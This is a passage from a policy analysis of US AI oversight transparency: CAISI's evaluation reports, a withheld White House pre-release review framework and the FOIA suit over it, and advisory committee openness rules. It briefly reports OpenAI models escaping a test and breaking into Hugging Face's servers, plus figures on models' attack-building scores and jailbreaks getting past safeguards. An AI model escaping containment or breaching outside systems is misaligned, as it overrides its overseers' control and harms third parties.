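The centre issued its September report as CAISI, but by mid-October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and NIST now also uses it on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September. The centre kept the same place in the government, so the new name is not evidence of a new policy on publishing.

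The Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" in its 8 November story about the centre's informal reporting to the White House, carried by ABC News. That is too broad if "research" means everything the centre writes. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reported that in October NIST and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much access to AI improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives a deadline of 22 February.

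The centre still publishes guidance on how to run tests and handle accidents. It published evaluations of Chinese models for three months after the reported order, though NIST's list shows none after GLM-5.3. It does not publish reports that are mainly about American models. The guidance is useful to companies, but legislators cannot learn from it how any model performed.

### The case for keeping results secret

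The administration has not publicly explained the order, but there is a serious case for it. The Journal linked it to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. By 2026 the cyber fears had a solid basis. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. A government report detailing what such a model could attack, and how well, might have shortened the defenders' head start.

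Secrecy also protects the tests. NSA staff learn which attacks work against real systems as part of their job. A cyber test built on that knowledge would be better than anything a university could write, but publishing the results might reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about.

A subtler argument for pausing publication is that the scores could reveal the threshold at which the government treats a model as dangerous enough for special handling. The executive order told the three agencies to set that threshold. If CAISI published a cyber score for every American model, anyone who knew which models had received special handling could work out roughly where the threshold was, and a developer could then train a model to score just below it. This would be a problem even if each score were harmless on its own, so a pause looks sensible while officials decide where to set the threshold.

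Like UK AISI, CAISI relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, and a developer embarrassed by a published result might not share its next model.

Together these arguments justify withholding test methods, as well as results for unreleased models. They are much less convincing for released models, because CAISI kept publishing figures about those. CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), appeared more than five weeks after the reported order. It lists scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on nine tests, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. On the test of building software attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Officials evidently thought it safe to publish American models' scores on this test in a report about a Chinese model.

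The case for secrecy also weakens over time. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview only about five months after Anthropic announced that model. Once attackers can run a comparable model themselves, keeping the older model's results secret protects much less.

### Objections from both parties

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was essential and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

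This request is modest, and it fits the security case better than a blanket order does, because officials could withhold a dangerous method and still publish the date of a test or an overall result. It would also let the officials who want secrecy decide what is possible. Budd's main example, the DeepSeek reports, turned out to be the kind of work that CAISI was allowed to continue.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, raised a different complaint in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He objected that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the AI Action Plan it was supposed to study both. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports. He also pointed out that the centre had no permanent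 director, because the White House had removed one in April after four days and the next had resigned in July.

Khanna was right that the GLM-5.2 report has no section on how often the model repeats party narratives, which the September 2025 evaluation measured for DeepSeek's models. But the V4 report, which CAISI published a month before the June executive order, has no such section either, so the order can't be the whole explanation. CAISI may have run the tests without publishing the results, or it may have stopped testing for propaganda to concentrate on cyberattacks, which would be a defensible choice for a small team. A public answer to Khanna's question would have helped explain the omission, but the department did not give one.

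### Whether readers should still trust the reports

There is an innocent explanation for reporting publicly on Chinese models and privately on American ones. The Chinese models that CAISI assessed were mostly open-weight. Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall it, attackers can study it directly, and a public warning mainly helps people considering using it. By contrast, the developer of a closed American model can fix a weakness that CAISI reports privately.

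This explains a lot, but not everything. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published their findings on Kimi K3, including that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot had said it would release the weights by 27 July, so for those few days the model was still closed and Moonshot might have fixed the weakness. American companies release open-weight models too. CAISI tested one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for the 2025 report, but only as a comparison for DeepSeek. If openness really determined what CAISI publishes, it would publish a full report on the next major American open-weight model.

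The individual reports look fairly reliable. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack used in its tests and refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even though readers might take either result as a reason to use a Chinese model. The AI Security Institute ran its own narrow cyber tasks and also placed GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6.

Readers can't trust the overall impression CAISI's reports give, in which American models appear as the standard that Chinese ones fail to meet. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. Either CAISI found nothing worth mentioning or the companies didn't mention it. A hospital choosing between an American model and a Chinese one would learn about the Chinese model's weak points from the US government, and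 about the American model's from the British government or the company selling it. Fasano and colleagues, for instance, report that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time but never succeeded against Anthropic's own protected models. That may well be true, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, so CAISI would be a better judge.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which adds to the doubt. In August 2026 the department removed the ban on political interference in science from its scientific integrity policy, so a CAISI scientist told to soften a finding has one less rule to cite. Readers now have less reason to assume that nobody would alter a CAISI result, though there appears to be no public evidence that anyone has.

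Small unexplained changes matter more in these conditions. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody edited it after CAISI finished the assessment. This was probably a routine update. The July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 percent on a test of building attacks, but the Kimi K3 page gives it 24 percent on the same test and doesn't explain the difference. NIST marks that page as updated on 12 August but doesn't say what it changed. NIST could describe each edit in a sentence with almost no effort and without revealing any secrets.

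## The lawsuit over the unpublished US testing framework

The June executive order that gave CAISI's parent department only a consultative role also told officials to create a "voluntary framework" with AI developers for submitting new models for government review. The White House finished the framework by 1 August 2026 but has not published it. When a non-profit group sued for a copy, the government relied partly on an exemption meant to keep advisers candid. The framework is a set of rules rather than advice, so the case shows how far officials will extend the argument for confidential advice.

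### What the White House finished and who saw it

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and some others. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies attended.

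Even those companies may not have a copy. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies were "essentially relying on memory".

The public knows about the contents only from leaks. Sources told Axios for an earlier story, *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff might lose access to their model while officials examined it.

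The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the same. Axios found that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents their models cause before release. This gap is notable because in July OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

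Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and the "evolving nature" of the document, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the same outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark for testing models, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This seems right for most of what has leaked, since knowing that the review lasts 30 days, for example, can't help anyone cheat on a test.

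Secrecy may also make the scheme less effective. Participation is voluntary, and Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

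The framework also lets "trusted partners" use powerful models before anyone else. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration, warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, without public rules, an administration could give early access to one political party before an election and deny it to the other. It offers this as a hypothetical and has no evidence that it has happened. But outsiders could not rule it out without knowing who the partners are or how officials chose them.

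### From the request to the refusal

Protect Democracy describes itself as a non-partisan group working to stop American democracy from becoming more authoritarian. On 7 August it used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request the framework from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the complete text and information on who was taking part and what legal authority the government was using.

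Protect Democracy asked the agencies to hurry. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group appealed the next day and sued on 1 September, before the ordinary deadline of 20 working days passed. It also sought an injunction and proposed that the court order the agencies to hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026).

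Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) gives three reasons for disclosing the framework quickly. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share software vulnerabilities. Companies and independent evaluators were working on ways to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but couldn't know whether the government's review tested for that kind of failure. And developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a framework disclosed after a normal lawsuit might already have governed several rounds of releases. Much AI advice becomes outdated just as quickly, so a one-year publication delay, though short for a historical archive, could outlast the models the advice was about.

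The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but officials had redacted almost everything. The pages revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The narrower request was much easier for the agencies to handle. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month.

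On 30 October ONCD replied by letter for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies have no such document or they didn't find it. There appears to be no public court ruling on the exemptions yet.

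### What the government withheld and why

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The messages to the labs start five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were evidently approving partners before they had finished the rules for approving them.

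Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. ONCD applied it to the framework and the messages, claiming that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But an official who declined to describe the framework to Axios on 3 August seemed to imply that it was unclassified, saying the White House was not going to "broadcast" things "to everyone" just because they were "unclassified". The June order called for a classified benchmarking process but did not say that the framework should be classified.

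The government may have classified the document between August and October. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, provided that a senior official oversees the decision. It is also possible that only some passages are classified, or that the official was speaking imprecisely.

Each explanation has a problem. If the framework was classified when officials showed it to the companies, everyone who saw it should have had a security clearance. If only some passages are classified, the agencies should release the rest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has said that agencies must disclose the non-exempt parts of a document unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with the exempt parts. Details of how the government guards an unreleased model could well help a thief, but a sentence excluding open-weight models would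 not. Still, judges usually defer to agencies about harm to national security, so Exemption 1 may be the government's best chance of keeping the framework secret, despite the official's remark.

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires or permits secrecy. It is useful to the government because an agency relying on it doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause harm. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share warnings about cyber threats by promising, among other things, that FOIA requesters won't get them. The Act protects "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a software flaw, and "defensive measures" against threats. A company's report of a flaw clearly qualifies. It is much less clear that the Act covers the government's own rules for reviewing models or a list of organisations with early access to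 a model. The government might argue that choosing trusted partners is part of a defensive measure, since those partners can use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it. But that would stretch a law about sharing threat information to cover most of the programme.

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside parties. ONCD applied it only to the 28 messages, explaining that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had given it for national security purposes. This is a fairly good reason to withhold some names, since a company might not want rivals to know its customers, and attackers might target an organisation because it has an unusually capable model. But it doesn't justify hiding how many partners there are, what sectors they work in or how officials approved them. Agencies don't normally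 have to create new records to answer a FOIA request, so the public would probably get those details only if the government chose to publish them.

### The exemption for advice

Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies that a court would let the government keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The government invoked the deliberative process, presidential communications and attorney-client privileges under this exemption for the framework and the draft order.

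The deliberative process exemption covers advice given before a decision. It is meant to let officials suggest bad ideas, criticise their bosses' plans and change their minds without having to defend every draft in public. It also stops the public from mistaking a rejected proposal for government policy. The exemption does not protect the policy itself. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court distinguished discussions that precede a decision from the rules an agency goes on to apply. Agencies must disclose those rules, because otherwise the government could hold people to rules they had no way to read.

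Agencies must also show that they could reasonably foresee harm from disclosure. Congress added this requirement to FOIA in 2016, partly because agencies had been withholding harmless documents that an exemption technically covered. In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an agency must explain how releasing the particular material would cause the harm, and that general statements about chilling frank discussion aren't enough.

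The draft executive order fits the exemption well. It is dated nine days before Trump signed the final version and, according to the index, includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Anyone who compared the draft with the signed order might work out what the lawyers had objected to, and the lawyers might be less blunt about their doubts next time. Yet this draft is the only record the government offered in response to the request about its legal authority. The government would have a weaker case for withholding a legal opinion that officials had adopted as the basis for the programme, but the index lists no such opinion.

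The rule that lets agencies withhold drafts fits the finished framework badly. The government's best argument is that the framework was still evolving. Forlini (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the version companies saw on 4 August was final. A document doesn't become policy just because it is the latest draft. In *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold draft opinions that turned out to be their last word on a proposal, because the agencies had not treated them as settled. But the White House had called this framework complete, and the companies at the briefing had agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. Officials may well amend it later, but they also amend published regulations, so the possibility of changes doesn't make it a draft.

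A more basic problem is that Exemption 5 covers communications inside the government, while the framework is an arrangement with private companies, some of which commented on a draft. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal advice, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI companies commenting on rules for their own products are in a similar position. Showing a document to outsiders also usually ends attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication.

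The presidential communications privilege may help the government more, since it can protect final documents as well as drafts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request for the framework, told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the agencies "do not have executive privilege". That may be too sweeping, because the privilege can cover a document held by an agency if the President or his close advisers asked for it. But courts apply the privilege narrowly. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive by President Obama on foreign development, partly because officials had circulated it widely within the government. The White House showed the framework to people outside the government as well.

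### Whether disclosure laws make officials less frank

The deliberative process exemption is based on the assumption that officials who expect disclosure will say less, or write less down. Researchers at University College London (UCL) looked for this effect in Britain, whose Freedom of Information Act came into force in 2005. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover published the main study, *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*, in 2010. They interviewed officials, surveyed people who had requested information, and analysed press stories and rulings on disputed requests.

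They found that the Act had made government more open and accountable but had done little to improve decisions or public trust. They also found little evidence that it had made officials generally less frank. Some described people avoiding written records on politically sensitive matters. But officials also had a strong reason to keep records, because having no record of a decision could get them into worse trouble than releasing one. Where records had become thinner, the Act's effect was hard to separate from that of other causes, such as the fear of leaks and the speed of email. A second UCL study, *Town Hall Transparency?* (2011), examined English local government and also found scattered examples of lost candor rather than a general decline.

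The interviews are weak evidence that nothing changed. An official who had stopped recording advice would have to admit to poor practice to say so, and a minister may never learn what an adviser decided not to say. The researchers also studied the Act's early years, before officials had much experience of seeing sensitive advice released. Comparing similar policy papers from before and after 2005 would have been a stronger test.

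In 2015 the British government set up an Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, chaired by Lord Burns, a former head of the Treasury's civil service. It received around 30,000 responses to its call for evidence and held two days of hearings. In its March 2016 report, the commission concluded that the Freedom of Information Act was generally working well. It did not determine how much candor officials had lost, but it took the concern seriously enough to recommend stronger protection for internal policy discussions. The government decided not to change the law.

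The commission gathered opinions and did not measure behaviour. Most of its responses came from people who had chosen to write in, often as part of campaigns. The former ministers and officials who worried about candor had an interest in keeping their advice private, though they also had first-hand experience that no outside researcher could match. The commission's members included Jack Straw and Michael Howard, both former home secretaries, so it had more in common with people who receive confidential advice than with people who ask for its release.

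One of the commission's recommendations is a good challenge to the American rule. The commission wanted the law to make clear that the case for protecting policy discussions does not weaken merely because ministers have made their decision. An adviser might soften a blunt memo just as much if she expects it to be published the day after the decision as the day before. This is a reason to protect the memo for some time after the decision, though not the decision itself.

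The British evidence suggests that disclosure laws reduce candor only slightly in ordinary government work, and perhaps more on the most sensitive subjects. Frontier AI is probably one of those subjects, since an adviser may have to say that a powerful company's product is dangerous. The UCL findings might therefore understate the risk for AI safety advisers. They also concern laws that leave most internal papers unpublished, so they don't show how advisers would behave if they knew that everything they wrote would be published.

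This does little to justify withholding the framework, because its text would show what the government decided but not who argued for what. Secrecy hasn't ensured good records either, since the companies ended up working from memory even though officials kept the document secret. People who worry about disclosure laws often warn that those laws will lead to poor records because officials will stop writing things down.

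## US advisory committees under the open-meetings law

FOIA lets people ask for documents that officials have already written. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) also lets the public watch many of the government's outside advisers at work. Congress passed it because advisory committees were multiplying with little oversight, and legislators feared that private interests could secretly steer them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees under the Act in the 2023 fiscal year.

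### What the Act opens

FACA covers most groups that the President or an agency sets up or controls in order to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The law's text, *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) in the U.S. Code, requires such a group to file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette), and let the public attend and submit written statements. The group must also keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and let people inspect its papers, including drafts, unless a FOIA exemption applies. The Act therefore opens the record of a group's deliberations to the public, as well as its findings and recommendations.

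Committees normally have to give 15 days' notice of a meeting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). The chair then has up to 90 days to certify the minutes.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Notice of Public Meeting of the Alaska Advisory Committee* (2025) shows how an ordinary committee gives notice of an open meeting. On 10 June 2025 the commission announced an hour-long video meeting for 27 June, with an agenda, a link for the public to listen and time for public comments. In the same issue of the Federal Register, NIST announced a six-hour meeting of the judges for a business award that would be closed to the public throughout, because the judges would discuss applicants' proprietary data.

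The President or the head of the agency must give written reasons for closing all or part of a meeting. The ten permitted grounds come from the Government in the Sunshine Act and include national security and trade secrets. None of them protects frank discussion in general, so the deliberative process exemption has no real counterpart for these meetings. An adviser who wants to raise an awkward doubt at a meeting must usually do so in public.

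The Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015) reported that agencies closed 71.1 percent of advisory committee meetings in the 2014 fiscal year. Many of these meetings were held to review grant applications, so the figure overstates how much policy advice the public missed.

When a committee that advises the President gives him a public report, the Act also requires him to tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing. This should apply to the report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, if the council makes it public.

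### Ways round it

Committees can most easily avoid an open debate by holding it before the public meeting. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a subcommittee can write a report in private and the parent can approve it in public. Members can also meet privately to gather information or draft position papers. They may therefore have little left to disagree about when the public meeting begins. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, suggested letting committees deliberate over a longer period on a public web forum. That would have made some of this preparation public, but nobody had adopted the idea by October 2023.

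An agency can also take advice from a group without creating a committee under the Act, as long as each member gives their own opinion. If an official invites ten AI executives to a meeting and asks each what worries them most, FACA probably doesn't apply, but it may well apply if she asks them to agree on a recommendation. This gives officials a reason to avoid asking for a joint view, even when one would be more useful.

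Committees made up entirely of federal employees are exempt too, as are those advising the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt his office's committees if he decides that national security prevents them from complying. This could matter for AI because the current director, Jay Clayton, leads a new government task force on it. The task force set up a risk study and various committees at its first meeting in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). FACA doesn't cover those committees if they contain only federal employees, and Clayton may be able to exempt them even if they include professors or company staff.

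Finally, an administration can stop a committee from working. Committees can meet only with the approval of a designated federal official, who must attend and can adjourn the meeting. Agencies can also abolish committees they created. The government ended 150 committees at science agencies in 2025, according to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

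### The National Academies compromise of 1997

The National Academy of Sciences is a private organisation that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. For 25 years it assumed that FACA did not apply to its study panels. Then three animal welfare groups sued for access to the meetings of a panel revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals. The panel had held public forums but deliberated in private.

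Because the government had not set up the panel, the question was whether it had "utilized" the panel. Judge Silberman (1997), writing for a federal appeals court in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*, ruled that it had. The Supreme Court had earlier given the Academy's committees as its main example of what Congress meant by the word, and he thought a lower court had to follow that reasoning. The Academy argued that open meetings would inhibit candid exchange, but the ruling did not depend on whether this was true.

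The White House budget office warned that more than 450 Academy panels might now come under FACA. *Federal Research* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, sets out the Academy's objections. The Academy's main concern was independence, because a federal official would have to attend every meeting and the agency paying for a study could then put pressure on the people writing it. The Academy also expected open deliberation to stifle debate and put off potential members, and feared that people would remember a panel's first draft whatever the panel finally concluded. Getting a charter for each panel would take an estimated 6 to 12 months.

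GAO asked 12 current and former panel members whether they would serve if deliberations were open. Two said they would, six said it depended on the topic, three said they probably would not, and one did not answer directly. This is weak evidence for the Academy's case because the Academy chose the 12, and people often accept conditions they say they would refuse. But half said it depended on the topic, so open meetings might deter more experts from joining panels on contentious subjects such as frontier AI.

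Congress settled the matter within weeks of the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal. The bill's sponsor, Stephen Horn, told the House that even the groups that had won the case agreed that the Academy should not face the full Act. The text in the Congressional Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) removed Academy panels from FACA and gave them rules of their own:

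| Stage | What the public gets | What the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Names, short biographies, any unavoidable conflicts of interest and a chance to comment | Readers, from advisers with hidden interests |
| Gathering evidence | Open meetings with outside witnesses, and copies of their papers | Critics' chance to answer the evidence |
| Deliberating and drafting | A brief summary of who attended and what topics they discussed | Members' freedom to disagree and change their minds |
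| Outside review | Principal reviewers' names, after publication | Reviewers, from lobbying while they work |
| Final report | The full text, or a shortened one if parts are secret | The findings, from an agency that would rather bury them |

An agency may not use a panel's advice if the Academy broke these rules or if the agency managed or controlled the panel. This is a clever way to enforce the rules, because it gives the agency a reason to insist on openness and not to interfere with the panel.

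The compromise still lets the Academy close evidence sessions on any ground in FOIA, including the deliberative process exemption. The Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, promised legislators in writing that the Academy did not intend to use that exemption, but the promise is not in the statute.

In the first six months the Academy seems to have kept to the spirit of the deal. It held 353 meetings under the new rules and closed at least part of 300 of them, mostly to draft reports. It closed only seven evidence sessions on FOIA grounds. It posted summaries for 90 percent of the meetings with closed parts, on average about two weeks later. The public made little use of its right to comment on panel members. GAO found 13 comments, three of which criticised particular people, and the Academy later dropped one of those people from consideration.

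An Academy-style panel on frontier AI would probably have to close more of its evidence sessions, because companies would describe unreleased models and ways to misuse them. It could still name its members and publish its report. But the compromise almost entirely gives up attributing advice to individual members, because the whole panel is the author of every conclusion and the summaries need not record who disagreed.

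### Two AI committees, one open and one exempt

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) worked under FACA. Congress created it through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to advise the President on subjects ranging from competitiveness to legal rights. Its members came from universities, non-profits and companies. NAIAC (2024) says it put all its published work online, along with videos of its public meetings and expert briefings. Its first annual report proposed 24 actions. In January 2025 it voted in public on a draft list of ten priorities for the new Trump administration, as FedScoop (2025) reported.

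It is hard to tell whether the government adopted any of this advice. In October 2023, the committee published a recommendation called *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (NIST, 2025). On 1 November, the government announced the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The recommendation was at most a few weeks old by then, so officials had almost certainly begun planning the institute before they read it. A formal response from the President of the kind FACA requires would help show which ideas he had accepted, but there appears to be no public response to NAIAC's reports.

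NAIAC still formally exists. It was not among the 14 committees that the Commerce Department used its discretion to abolish in 2025. But according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a page last updated in July 2026, no meetings are scheduled, so the open-meetings law is of little use to the public here. NIST still invites nominations, but people have to email to find out who the current members are.

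The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board had more powerful members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. President Biden ordered the department to set up the board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security exempted the board from FACA because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to the department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). The U.S. Code's *Advisory committees* (2019) allows the Secretary to exempt the department's committees.

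The sensitivity of the subject doesn't explain why the board needed a complete exemption, because under FACA the Secretary could have closed any session that dealt with security or trade secrets while still announcing meetings and publishing a yearly summary. With the exemption, the department had to publish only a notice of the board's purpose and membership. The notice limited the board to 35 members and described the kinds of people who would serve, but didn't name them. The department released the names separately.

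The exemption also matters because it let executives privately advise an official whose department could affect their businesses. The members represented their organisations, and the Secretary chaired the board himself. This arrangement could encourage candid warnings, but it could equally help the executives lobby.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that recommended voluntary safety responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. The department had therefore accepted at least some of the board's advice, though it is unclear how many companies followed the framework. Readers could see the final recommendations, but not which proposals the members had dropped or whether the companies had argued for weaker recommendations.

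On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). The department then abolished the board, effective 7 March. The board's secrecy probably had nothing to do with this, since the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended seven other bodies at the same time.

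NAIAC left a much fuller public record than the board, but comparing the two can't show whether openness made its advice better or worse. NAIAC had been working since 2022, while the board had members for only about nine months, so counting their publications would be unfair to the board. NAIAC also had a much broader remit, and Congress created it, while a cabinet secretary created the board. Any of these differences could explain why one body had more influence than the other.

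The comparison is even weaker evidence about candor, because without minutes from the board, nobody outside it can compare what its members said with what NAIAC's members said in public. The chief executives may have spoken more freely without reporters present, but they may also have been more guarded in front of their competitors.

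## The International AI Safety Report and the EU scientific panel

American officials decided committee by committee how open to be, sometimes after the advisers had started work. Two newer bodies had publication rules before they gave any advice. The International AI Safety Report reviews the research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how to reduce the risks. Its writers publish everything they conclude, but they are not allowed to recommend policies. The European Union's scientific panel can warn the officials who enforce EU law that an AI model looks dangerous. The warning can lead to action against the company, though the public may never hear of it.

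### Who writes the report

Governments agreed to commission the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. UK AISI provides the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home, according to the UK government (2025).

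More than 30 people, mostly from universities and research groups, wrote the second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and then three groups commented on a full draft. The first was the Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The second was a group of senior advisers, who ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could escape human control, to Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical of such warnings. The third came from civil society and industry, and included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses.

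The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for producing the report. The chair has the final say over the scope, the writers and the wording. Governments' nominees meet at least twice, comment on drafts and see a near-final version. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

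The chair's final say matters because some nominees work for the governments that chose them. The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* lists officials from the European Commission and a Kenyan ministry alongside professors. When the UK government announced the report's rules, it said they drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a determined government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Under the AI report's rules, a government's nominee can only argue and then ask for a footnote.

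Officials wrote this procedure for the first report and intended to revise it before later ones. No later version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether nominees had the same right to a footnote in 2026.

### What readers can see of the disagreements

The report is fairly good at describing disagreements among researchers in general. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* describes how the interim version set out experts' differing views on the chances of large-scale unemployment and AI-enabled terrorism. The 2026 writers thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. That is honest, but a government can't easily plan for all three. The writers tried to help by adding more specific scenarios and forecasts, using work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

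Disagreements among the people who worked on the report are much harder to see. The 2026 edition names all the main contributors, with a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, including the chair. It has no appendix of differing views, so any formal dissent would have to be in the footnotes. A nominee who lost an argument might also have decided not to pursue a footnote because it wasn't worth the effort.

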